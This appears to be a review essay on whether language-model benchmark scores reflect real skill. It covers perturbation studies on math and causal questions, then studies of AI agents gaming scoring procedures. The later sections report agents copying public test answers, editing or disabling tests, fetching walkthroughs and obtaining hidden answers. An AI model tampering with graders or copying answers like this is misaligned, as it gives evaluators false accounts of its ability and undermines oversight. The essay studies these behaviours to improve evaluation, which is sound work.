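In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% and 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and more generally that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

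Each original score rests on only 100 questions, so it is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, but the standard error of the original score is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 0.032, or 3.2 points,

and a drop of 5.9 points is less than twice that. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), and with the test they prefer, which allows for error in both scores, the drops are not statistically significant.

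Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a school problem should solve every version of it, so chance should play almost no part. A model could fall short of this demanding standard by making occasional slips and still have most of the skill the benchmark measures.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for each problem's difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, larger numbers no longer made a measurable difference. For two models, Gemma-2-9B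 and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

A test with 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points, so the other 12 models' scores may also have fallen slightly. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. OpenAI's models in the 2024 study showed no consistent trend with size. GPT-4o-mini lost 3.3 points and GPT-4o lost almost nothing, but o1-preview lost 3.3 points while o1-mini gained 1.5.

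### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

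The table compares accuracy on the versions with new names and numbers, before and after the researchers added such a clause. It leaves out several models for which the paper, probably by mistake, lists identical scores for the base and fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Without the clause (%) | With the clause (%) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 78% |
| Phi-3-small | 83.7 | 24.5 | 71% |
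| Phi-3-medium | 82.5 | 29.4 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 34% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 17% |

Within each family, the larger model lost less accuracy. This is evidence against premise 3 of the argument about scale, that larger models use shortcuts more, at least for this habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that newer models lost more accuracy than older ones, but some of the older models had little to lose. Gemma-2B was right only 8.2% of the time before the clause was added.

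Llama3-8B did no better when the prompt included eight solved examples, whether they were versions of the same problem without the clause or other problems whose solutions ignored such clauses.

Some of the clauses are arguably unfair. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give three of the loaves and two of the muffins to charity. The answer in the key is $60, which includes the donated items. Both o1 models left them out and answered $39. A pupil might do the same, because "if" usually introduces a condition that matters, and teachers seldom mention a donation for no reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell how many of the models' errors people would also make.

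### Telling difficulty from a shortcut

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems, but only 80% after someone adds an irrelevant clause to each. The clause may have made the problems harder to read, the model may tend to use every number in a problem, or both.

A control version can separate these explanations if it adds similar material but still lets the shortcut work. In the kiwi problem, the added clause could be that Oliver gave five of the kiwis away. Subtracting five is then correct, so a model that uses every number gets the right answer. The table shows three ways the same 10-point drop could arise.

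| Version | Difficulty only | Shortcut only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Added clause, shortcut works | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Added clause, shortcut fails | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The drop in score from the original to the control version measures the added difficulty. The difference between the two versions with a clause measures how much the model relies on the shortcut. In the last column, the added difficulty accounts for four points and the shortcut for six.

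This calculation assumes that the two clauses are equally hard to handle. Testing people on both versions can help check this. If they also do worse when the clause is irrelevant than when it matters, the wording may be ambiguous or the answer key wrong. The test must also be large enough. With 100 separate problems in each version, the difference between 86% and 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 problems in each, the standard error is less than 2 points.

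*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) used a related control, replacing each irrelevant clause with filler that had the same length and number of digits. When models wrote out their reasoning, this filler lowered accuracy by about 5 points, roughly half as much as the irrelevant clauses did. Filler without any numbers had no measurable effect, so extra length does not explain the drop. An unused number causes some of it, and the rest comes from how the models interpret the clause.

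### Small changes that call for a different method

Changing only the numbers in a problem does not test whether a model knows when to use a method it has learned. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variation of each problem. Both are small edits, but the original method still works on the simple version and no longer works on the hard one.

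In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 possible orders satisfy this, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

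| Model | Original (%) | Simple change (%) | Hard change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Simple changes to the problems made little difference to the scores of most of the 18 models. The clearest exception is MetaMath-13B. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5.2% of those from MATH's test set. After simple changes, it solved 7.3% of the training problems, so most of its apparent skill on them was memorization.

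Every model did worse on the hard versions, but stronger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy. Relative to their accuracy on the simple versions, o1-mini lost 17%, GPT-4o 36% and Llama 3.1 8B 68%. These figures don't measure shortcut reliance, because the hard versions also require more mathematics by design, and a model that used no shortcuts would probably still do worse on them.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. In one case, o1-mini listed every solution to an equation, as the original problem required, when the altered problem required only the smallest. Huang and colleagues expect such errors to become the next bottleneck as models improve. o1-mini failed on 22% of the hard versions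 and Claude on 61%, so o1-mini made far fewer errors of other kinds. Its larger share therefore does not mean that it made more errors from memorisation. Twenty cases are also too few to compare the models reliably.

Adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt helped nearly all models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected some errors and caused others. Both effects were larger in the large proprietary models than in the small open ones, and they mostly cancelled each other out. This resembles the earlier results on misleading prompts.

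### Hidden constraints

Altered questions can have shortcuts of their own. In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have taken this into account or may just default to driving as the safe answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, distinguish these explanations by also asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is better.

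Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. The two versions in a pair differ by a small edit. For instance, one involves moving a couch and the other moving a lamp. Five people judged each version without seeing the other, and two more checked that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer and the edit reversed the answer. They then gave the questions to ten models, seven times each. The table shows the accuracy of five models and of the people.

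| | Constraint applies (%) | Constraint removed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 60.6 | 70.5 |
| People | 96.5 | 90.2 | 93.3 |

If the shortcut is to follow the obvious cue, such as a short distance, the questions with a constraint are conflicting items and the others are agreeing items. All ten models did better on the conflicting items. GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% on agreeing items and 91.6% on conflicting items, so its reliance on the obvious cue is −22 points and it errs mostly by being too cautious. A test made up only of conflicting items (q = 0) rewards this caution. It overstates GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy by about 11 points, according to the formula in the section on how benchmarks reward shortcuts. Claude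 Opus 4.6 would come first on such a test, but it is fourth on average accuracy.

The human score is somewhat inflated because the same people's judgements also decided which questions to keep. The comparison between the two versions is still sound, and it matters to anyone building a test from known failures, because developers could raise the score on such a test by making a model cautious on every question.

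The ten models still fairly often missed the constraint that an object, such as the car, had to be at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time in these cases, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking over driving as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. At 100 metres, six preferred to walk to the car wash. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the preference towards driving but did not determine the answer.

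The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weak preference for walking in general rather than to a different kind of reasoning. That seems a little harsh. Its confidence varied with distance, as a person's might, but at 100 metres it preferred walking for coffee and driving for the car wash, so it passed their own test of changing the decision when the constraint changes.

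Model size made no consistent difference. Among Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the preference for walking to the car wash rose and fell without a trend. Li and colleagues also wrote a broader set of 500 prompts. On those with a hidden constraint, Qwen3-32B did about as well as Qwen3-14B (78.3% and 77.7%), while GPT-OSS-120B did worse than GPT-OSS-20B (70.6% and 75.4%).

Testing only one kind of item can reverse a comparison between model generations. GPT-5.4 scored 84.0% on the constrained prompts, slightly below GPT-5.2's 85.8%, but on prompts without the constraint it scored 78.2% to GPT-5.2's 64.0%. The newer model was clearly better overall, though the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because these prompts are less closely matched than the pairs in CORE-100.

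Attempts to fix the failure have the same problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. One prompt asked for a list of the conditions the goal requires. Only one of the 12 pairings of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable improvement in telling the two versions apart, and it was small. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious answer 31 points more often where no constraint applied and left its accuracy on the constrained questions almost unchanged.

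A grader can also misjudge answers to altered questions. When a GPT-5.4 grader received a description of the original version's constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained version as wrong. When it received only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it graded all 96 correctly.

### Medical questions

In medicine, the answer key may be disputable. Li and colleagues dropped a scenario about where to go with a broken bone because many urgent-care clinics treat simple fractures, so their planned answer was not clearly right. They also dropped a mental-health scenario whose constraint would hold only some of the time. They warn that no medical experts checked the remaining related questions.

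Another design alters the answer options. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", and the models became less accurate. A model that picks whichever diagnosis best matches the symptoms will fail on such questions, because the best match is gone. But the change can also make the task itself harder, since rejecting every diagnosis on a list can be harder than recognising the right one. And when a question asks for the best next step, a doctor could defend choosing the second-best treatment once the best has been removed from the options.

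One control would be to replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", so that the correct diagnosis stays on the list. If accuracy falls there too, the phrase itself is lowering it. Doctors could answer both versions, which would show how much harder the task becomes for people who know the medicine. If the model's accuracy dropped more than the doctors', that would be better evidence of a shortcut than the model's drop alone.

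### Causal questions written by a program

A program can write endless new questions, which prevents models from memorising the answers. CLadder generates causal reasoning questions by filling templates with a story, a set of causes and effects, and some probabilities, then calculates whether the answer is yes or no. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that the templates contain many shortcuts. For example, questions about whether an action makes an outcome more likely usually give the outcome's probability with and without the action. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the answer, whatever the causal structure.

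A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, got 87% of the questions right after training on features such as a question's length, certain words in it and a few of its numbers. Four language models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters scored 52% to 64% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, all four exceeded 80%, and they improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes.

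Scores on CLadder have risen with each generation of models, from 55.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning. Clarke and colleagues think newer models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. To test this, they deleted the background and the description of the causal structure, which a formal solution needs. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities.

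This is good evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't require formal causal reasoning, but weaker evidence about how the models answer the complete question. When information is missing, a model can fall back on general knowledge of what causes what, or on the most natural reading of the numbers.

The results for particular kinds of question also fit the shortcut explanation poorly. When a question asks whether a correlation within a selected group means that one thing affects another, the wording alone determines the answer. The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning got 58.6%, so it had evidently not learned the easiest pattern in the set. On counterfactual questions with fixed rules instead of probabilities, the random forest did no better than chance (48.6%), but GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning got 94.0%. The simple patterns Clarke and colleagues identified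 can't explain GPT-5.5's success on these questions, though there might be subtler shortcuts that the random forest's features missed.

Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, an independent set of similar questions with abstract names. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 48.6% and GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 50.3%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The gap between scores on the two benchmarks grew from 7 points for the older model to 44 for the newer one. Taken at face value, this would strongly support the worry that scores have risen much faster than skill.

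But the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and the four fine-tuned models scored between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder examples. If the leading models had learned CLadder's patterns in the same way, they should have beaten chance too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models don't seem to use the same transferable features. They also asked for one-word answers, and a model that gives the same answer to nearly every question would score about 50% on a balanced test. Counting how often each model said "yes", and repeating the test while letting the models write out full solutions, would show whether CounterBench measured their causal reasoning at all.

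### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Researchers can also start from a model's mistakes and look for their causes, which can uncover shortcuts that nobody would have thought to test. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They looked for errors that a misleading feature in the image might have caused, such as an open umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. To confirm the cause, they generated new images with and without the feature, and kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. That left 124 questions, each with ten new images that contain the feature.

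In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that filtering a test against one model puts that model at a disadvantage. The results for GPT-4o show how large this effect can be.

| Model | Ordinary questions (%) | Selected questions (%) | New images with the misleading feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 15.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.6 | 21.8 | 23.4 |
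| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 78.2 | 31.5 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 73.1 | 37.9 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 77.6 | 37.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 79.8 | 33.9 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o tied for last among 15 models on the selected questions but came third on the new images. The new images are easier in general, but GPT-4o gained far more from them than most of the other models did. Some of its original mistakes were probably bad luck, and selecting questions based on those mistakes guaranteed it a low score.

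The new images are therefore the better basis for comparing sizes, although the researchers also used GPT-4o's answers to them to decide which questions to keep. The gap between ordinary questions and new images grew from 30 points in the smaller Llama model to 40 in the larger. It shrank slightly from the smaller Qwen model to the larger, and from 50 points in GPT-4o-mini to 36 in GPT-4o. If large models tend to make the same mistakes, a set built from GPT-4o's errors will also lower other large models' scores, which could explain some of the Llama result. This explanation would be much less likely if the larger Llama model still had the wider gap on a second set built from a small model's errors.

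## AI agents that exploit the scoring procedure

An AI agent can open files, run programs and sometimes search the web, so it may be able to find a test's answers or interfere with the program that computes its score. Rewriting the questions does not remove this flaw, because it is in the scoring procedure. For example, an agent may pass a bug-fixing task without fixing the bug, even if the task is new, clearly worded and free of verbal clues.

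Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this evaluation cheating. They define it as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built the task, in a way that invalidates the measurement. The definition does not depend on what the model knew or intended. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the task's purpose.

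### Leaked solutions and gamed graders

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, an agent finds information during the test that gives the answer away, such as a published walkthrough. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen even on tasks written after the model's training ended. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic grader without fulfilling the task's purpose. For instance, if the grader only checks that certain tests pass, an agent may write code that handles only those tests.

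CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for both kinds. The shares in the table are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What the agent should do | What some agents did instead | Runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a practice system to find a secret string | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug in real software | Looked up a later version of the software | 0.1% |
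| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug in real software | Switched off a check or wrote code only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a known security flaw | Produced the required effect without using that flaw | 4.8% |

The counts for individual models are too small to show a trend with capability. CAISI found that only GPT-5 (three runs) and o3 (one run), two of the more capable models in the comparison, solved Cybench tasks using answers found online. But o4-mini was the only model that passed SWE-bench tasks with code written to suit the tests (5 of 498 tasks), and the much older GPT-4o was among the models that found loopholes in CVE-Bench.

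Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none ever guessed right. Only successful cheating raises a score, so attempts and successes need separate counts. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the tasks honestly. On the rest it tries to cheat a share *e* of the time, and a share *s* of those attempts succeed. Then

score = a + (1 − a) · e · s.

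If *a* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.4, cheating adds 2 points when 10% of attempts succeed and 18 points when 90% do. A more capable model may succeed more often, and so gain more from cheating even if it tries no more often. But it also has fewer unsolved tasks on which cheating could help.

### Exploits compared with statistical shortcuts

Like a shortcut, exploiting the scoring procedure produces a high score without the intended skill and fails when conditions change. However, a shortcut such as word overlap gives the right answer on only some items, while an exploit may work on every task in a benchmark.

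In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for flaws in a benchmark's scoring procedure and write a program that exploits them. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Most of the flaws affected either one task or all the tasks in a benchmark. If a flaw affects all the tasks, every task is an agreeing item (q = 1), and the benchmark has no conflicting items to expose the exploit.

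BenchJack instructed its agent to find exploits, so the audit does not show how often ordinary agents use them. Like the tests that withheld part of a question, the audit supports premise 1 of the argument about scale (a shortcut exists) but not premise 2 (models use it).

Wang and colleagues also describe a model that did use such a shortcut. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the known fix from the software's history. Counting those answers as failures lowers the score to about 61%. The model might have solved some of those tasks without copying, so its real success rate was probably between the two figures.

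Exploits also require more skill than most shortcuts. A small image network can learn to recognise a hospital's metal token, but an agent that games a grader has to work out how the grader operates and write code that satisfies it. We might therefore expect more capable models to succeed at this more often, even if they are no more willing to try. A successful exploit can be good evidence of programming ability without showing the ability the benchmark should measure.

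Agents can also respond to a rule against cheating, as later experiments show, whereas a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT cannot follow an instruction to ignore word overlap. For these reasons, score exploitation is better seen as a related problem than as another statistical shortcut, and it is closer to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The argument about scale can be restated for exploits, but it then needs its own evidence, because we can infer little from experiments on word overlap about whether an agent will tamper with a test.

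Wang and colleagues paired BenchJack, an agent that looks for flaws in benchmarks, with a second agent that repaired them. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, three rounds cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and two of the four ended with none. Repairs did much less for benchmarks in which the agent and the scoring program share an environment, because BenchJack found ways around them, so those benchmarks need to be redesigned.

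### AgentPressureBench

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exploit a score when a user keeps asking for a higher one. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs to make yes-or-no predictions from census data. The models had 600 training examples and a file of 200 public test examples that included the answers. Another 200 examples stayed hidden. For up to ten rounds, a simulated user reported the public score after each attempt and asked the model to improve it.

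The public score reached 100% in all ten runs, while average accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 usually began exploiting the scoring procedure in the first or second round, and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third or fourth.

An agent that copies all the answers scores 100% regardless of its skill, so the effect on comparisons depends on which agents copy. Suppose one agent would score 81% without copying and another 60%. If only the better one copies, its measured lead grows from 21 points to 40. If both copy, the lead disappears. Exploitation exaggerates progress only when newer or stronger models gain more from it.

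The main experiment, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted from competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. The tasks use tables, text or images. Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. They found exploitation in 403 runs (30%), on every task and by every agent except Llama 3.3 70B. (Their conclusion gives 462 runs, but 403 fits the rates they report for each family of models.)

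The harm to the real objective varied widely. When converting written Russian to its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers and scored 100% on the public examples and 97% on the hidden ones. When the instructions forbade copying, it scored 97% on both. When locating Japanese characters in images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on the public examples and 0.00 on the hidden ones.

Chen and colleagues found that more capable agents tended to exploit the scoring procedure more. To measure capability, they ranked the agents on each task by their best hidden score and averaged the ranks. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and exploitation, which is 1 if both put the agents in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation peaked at 0.77 over the first five rounds and was 0.72 over all 30.

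### What could explain the correlation

Much of this correlation could come from differences between two groups of models. Three Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely exploited the score. The other nine agents were newer GPT and Claude models. Suppose the first four came last on both measures, and that within each group capability and exploitation were unrelated. The four would have an average rank of 2.5 and the nine an average rank of 9, compared with 7 overall. The expected correlation would then be

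(4 × 4.5² + 9 × 2²) / 182 = 117/182 = 0.64,

where 182 is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks 1 to 13 and their average. So a contrast between two groups could produce most of the observed 0.72. Those groups differ in age, developer and training as well as capability. One of the models that rarely exploited, Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters, so large size alone does not make a model exploit scores.

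Model family matters. The GPT models exploited the scoring procedure in 61.0% of runs and the Claude models in 27.3%, although their average capability ranks were similar (0.62 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). Chen and colleagues also report figures for two of the four GPT models and averages for pairs of them, from which the other figures can be calculated.

| Model | Runs with exploitation | Average capability rank after 30 rounds |
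|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 0.58 |

The GPT models that exploited most had the lowest capability ranks, which probably reflects how capability was measured. The simulated user stopped a run once the public score was perfect, so an agent that copied the answers early had fewer rounds to improve its hidden score. That would make the correlation between capability and exploitation too low. The newer GPT models exploited far more than GPT-5.2, which fits a rising trend within this family.

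Training on the test answers could instead make an exploiting agent look more capable, because the extra data may improve its hidden score. Claude models did this in 71% of their rounds with exploitation, while GPT models copied answers in 94% of theirs. The benefit of training was probably small, since the public examples would add only about 6% to the training data in 26 of the 34 tasks and 11% to 22% in the other eight. But even a small gain can change an agent's rank. Measuring capability in separate runs without the answers would remove both problems.

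### Pressure and instructions

Chen and colleagues also varied the user's messages, testing four of the GPT and Claude agents on three tasks, for 12 runs per setting. Agents exploited the score by the fifth round in 3 runs with mild encouragement, 9 with the insistent messages of the main experiment, and 5 with insulting messages. Twelve runs are too few to show that insults reduce exploitation. The agents also did much better on the hidden examples when the user was mild.

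The wording of the rules had a larger effect. The default instructions told agents to improve the score "while respecting the task contract" but did not forbid using the public answers, and all 12 runs involved exploitation. That number fell to 9 when the instructions described the answers as part of a held-out test, and to 1 when they explicitly forbade using the answers for training, tuning or prediction.

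A fall from 12 runs to 1 is too large to be chance, though three tasks are a narrow basis for predicting how well such a rule would work elsewhere. It also means that part of the 30% exploitation rate in the main result reflects how agents interpret an unstated rule. Stronger agents may also be more likely to notice that the answers are there. The correlation might be weaker with an explicit ban, but testing that would require running all 13 agents under one.

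### Attempts that do not rise with capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no such trend. Its July 2026 analysis, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, covers GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models had to find secret strings in simulated computer systems, and no prompt encouraged them to cheat. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. All five models cheated in some runs, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that cheating depends on how developers train a model as well as on its capability, which fits the difference between the GPT and Claude families on AgentPressureBench.

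Five models are too few to rule out a trend, however. With five, a rank correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed. All five are also recent models from the two leading developers, and leaving out weaker models narrows the range of capability, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

AISI also counted attempts, but capability may affect success more than attempts. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) shows that even weak models may make attempts. The study asked agents based on TinyLlama, a very small model, and on a larger Qwen model to improve machine-learning programs. With each model, the agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs. The experiment used two agent designs in equal numbers, so a rate of exactly half could mean that one design always tried this and the other never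 did. In that case, the attempts depended on the design rather than the model. A small model may also edit the wrong file by mistake, which would count as an attempt here.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, counted successful cheating directly. They took programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they altered the expected result of a single test, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told agents in the prompt to follow the written instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rules, so these tasks work like a set made up only of conflicting items.

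GPT-5, the most capable of the eight models, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are smaller, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered test. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The 76% comes from an experiment in which agents could read and change the tests. The original SWE-bench hides them, so the figure does not estimate how much GPT-5's ordinary score was inflated. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. Models were also more likely to cheat on impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. But on ordinary tasks, cheating raises the score only when the model would otherwise fail, which happens mostly on harder tasks.

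Instructions also had a large effect on how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told it only to implement the function and leave the tests alone, but 1% of the time when the prompt also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. With that added instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, letting models hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

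The next table compares the three studies that looked for a trend with capability.

| | AgentPressureBench | AISI | ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, including much weaker ones | 5 recent leading models | 8, mostly leading models of 2025 |
| Tasks | Machine learning | Computer security | Programming with contradictory tests |
| What counts | Using the public answers | Trying a forbidden or out-of-scope action | Passing an impossible task |
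| Pressure | Up to 30 rounds of insistent requests | No prompt to cheat | Several tries, with test results |
| Trend with capability | Rising | None clear | Mostly rising, with exceptions |

These results are compatible if most leading models sometimes try to cheat and capability mainly affects how often they notice an opportunity and succeed. ImpossibleBench counts a failed attempt to cheat as honest behavior, which makes weak models look better behaved than they are. But nobody has yet tested this explanation by counting attempts and successes separately on the same tasks across a wide range of models.

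None of the three studies isolates the effect of scale. Their models differ in training method, developer and age, and most developers have not published their models' sizes. The studies therefore only indirectly support premise 3, that larger models use shortcuts more. A cleaner experiment would train several sizes of one model family in the same way and test them on the same exploitable tasks.

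### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much exploitation can distort a capability estimate. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time.

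Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. It exploited flaws in the test environment and, in some tasks, obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
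| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success overestimates the model unless it could have solved all of them. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is fair only if those tasks were no harder for it than others of the same length. For Sol, discarding them also removed all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

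Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 50/80 = 62.5% if we discard the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's three estimates are much further apart than these rates because a time horizon magnifies differences near the top of the scale.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, so that

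odds of success on a task of t hours = H / t,

where H is the time horizon. A model that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks has odds of 1.5, which makes H 12 hours. At 80% the odds are 4 and H is 32 hours. At 95% the odds are 19 and H is 152 hours. When a model passes nearly all the longest tasks in the set, whether honestly or not, a few results can change the estimate enormously.

METR's measurements were imprecise even without much cheating, and cheating made them much worse. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

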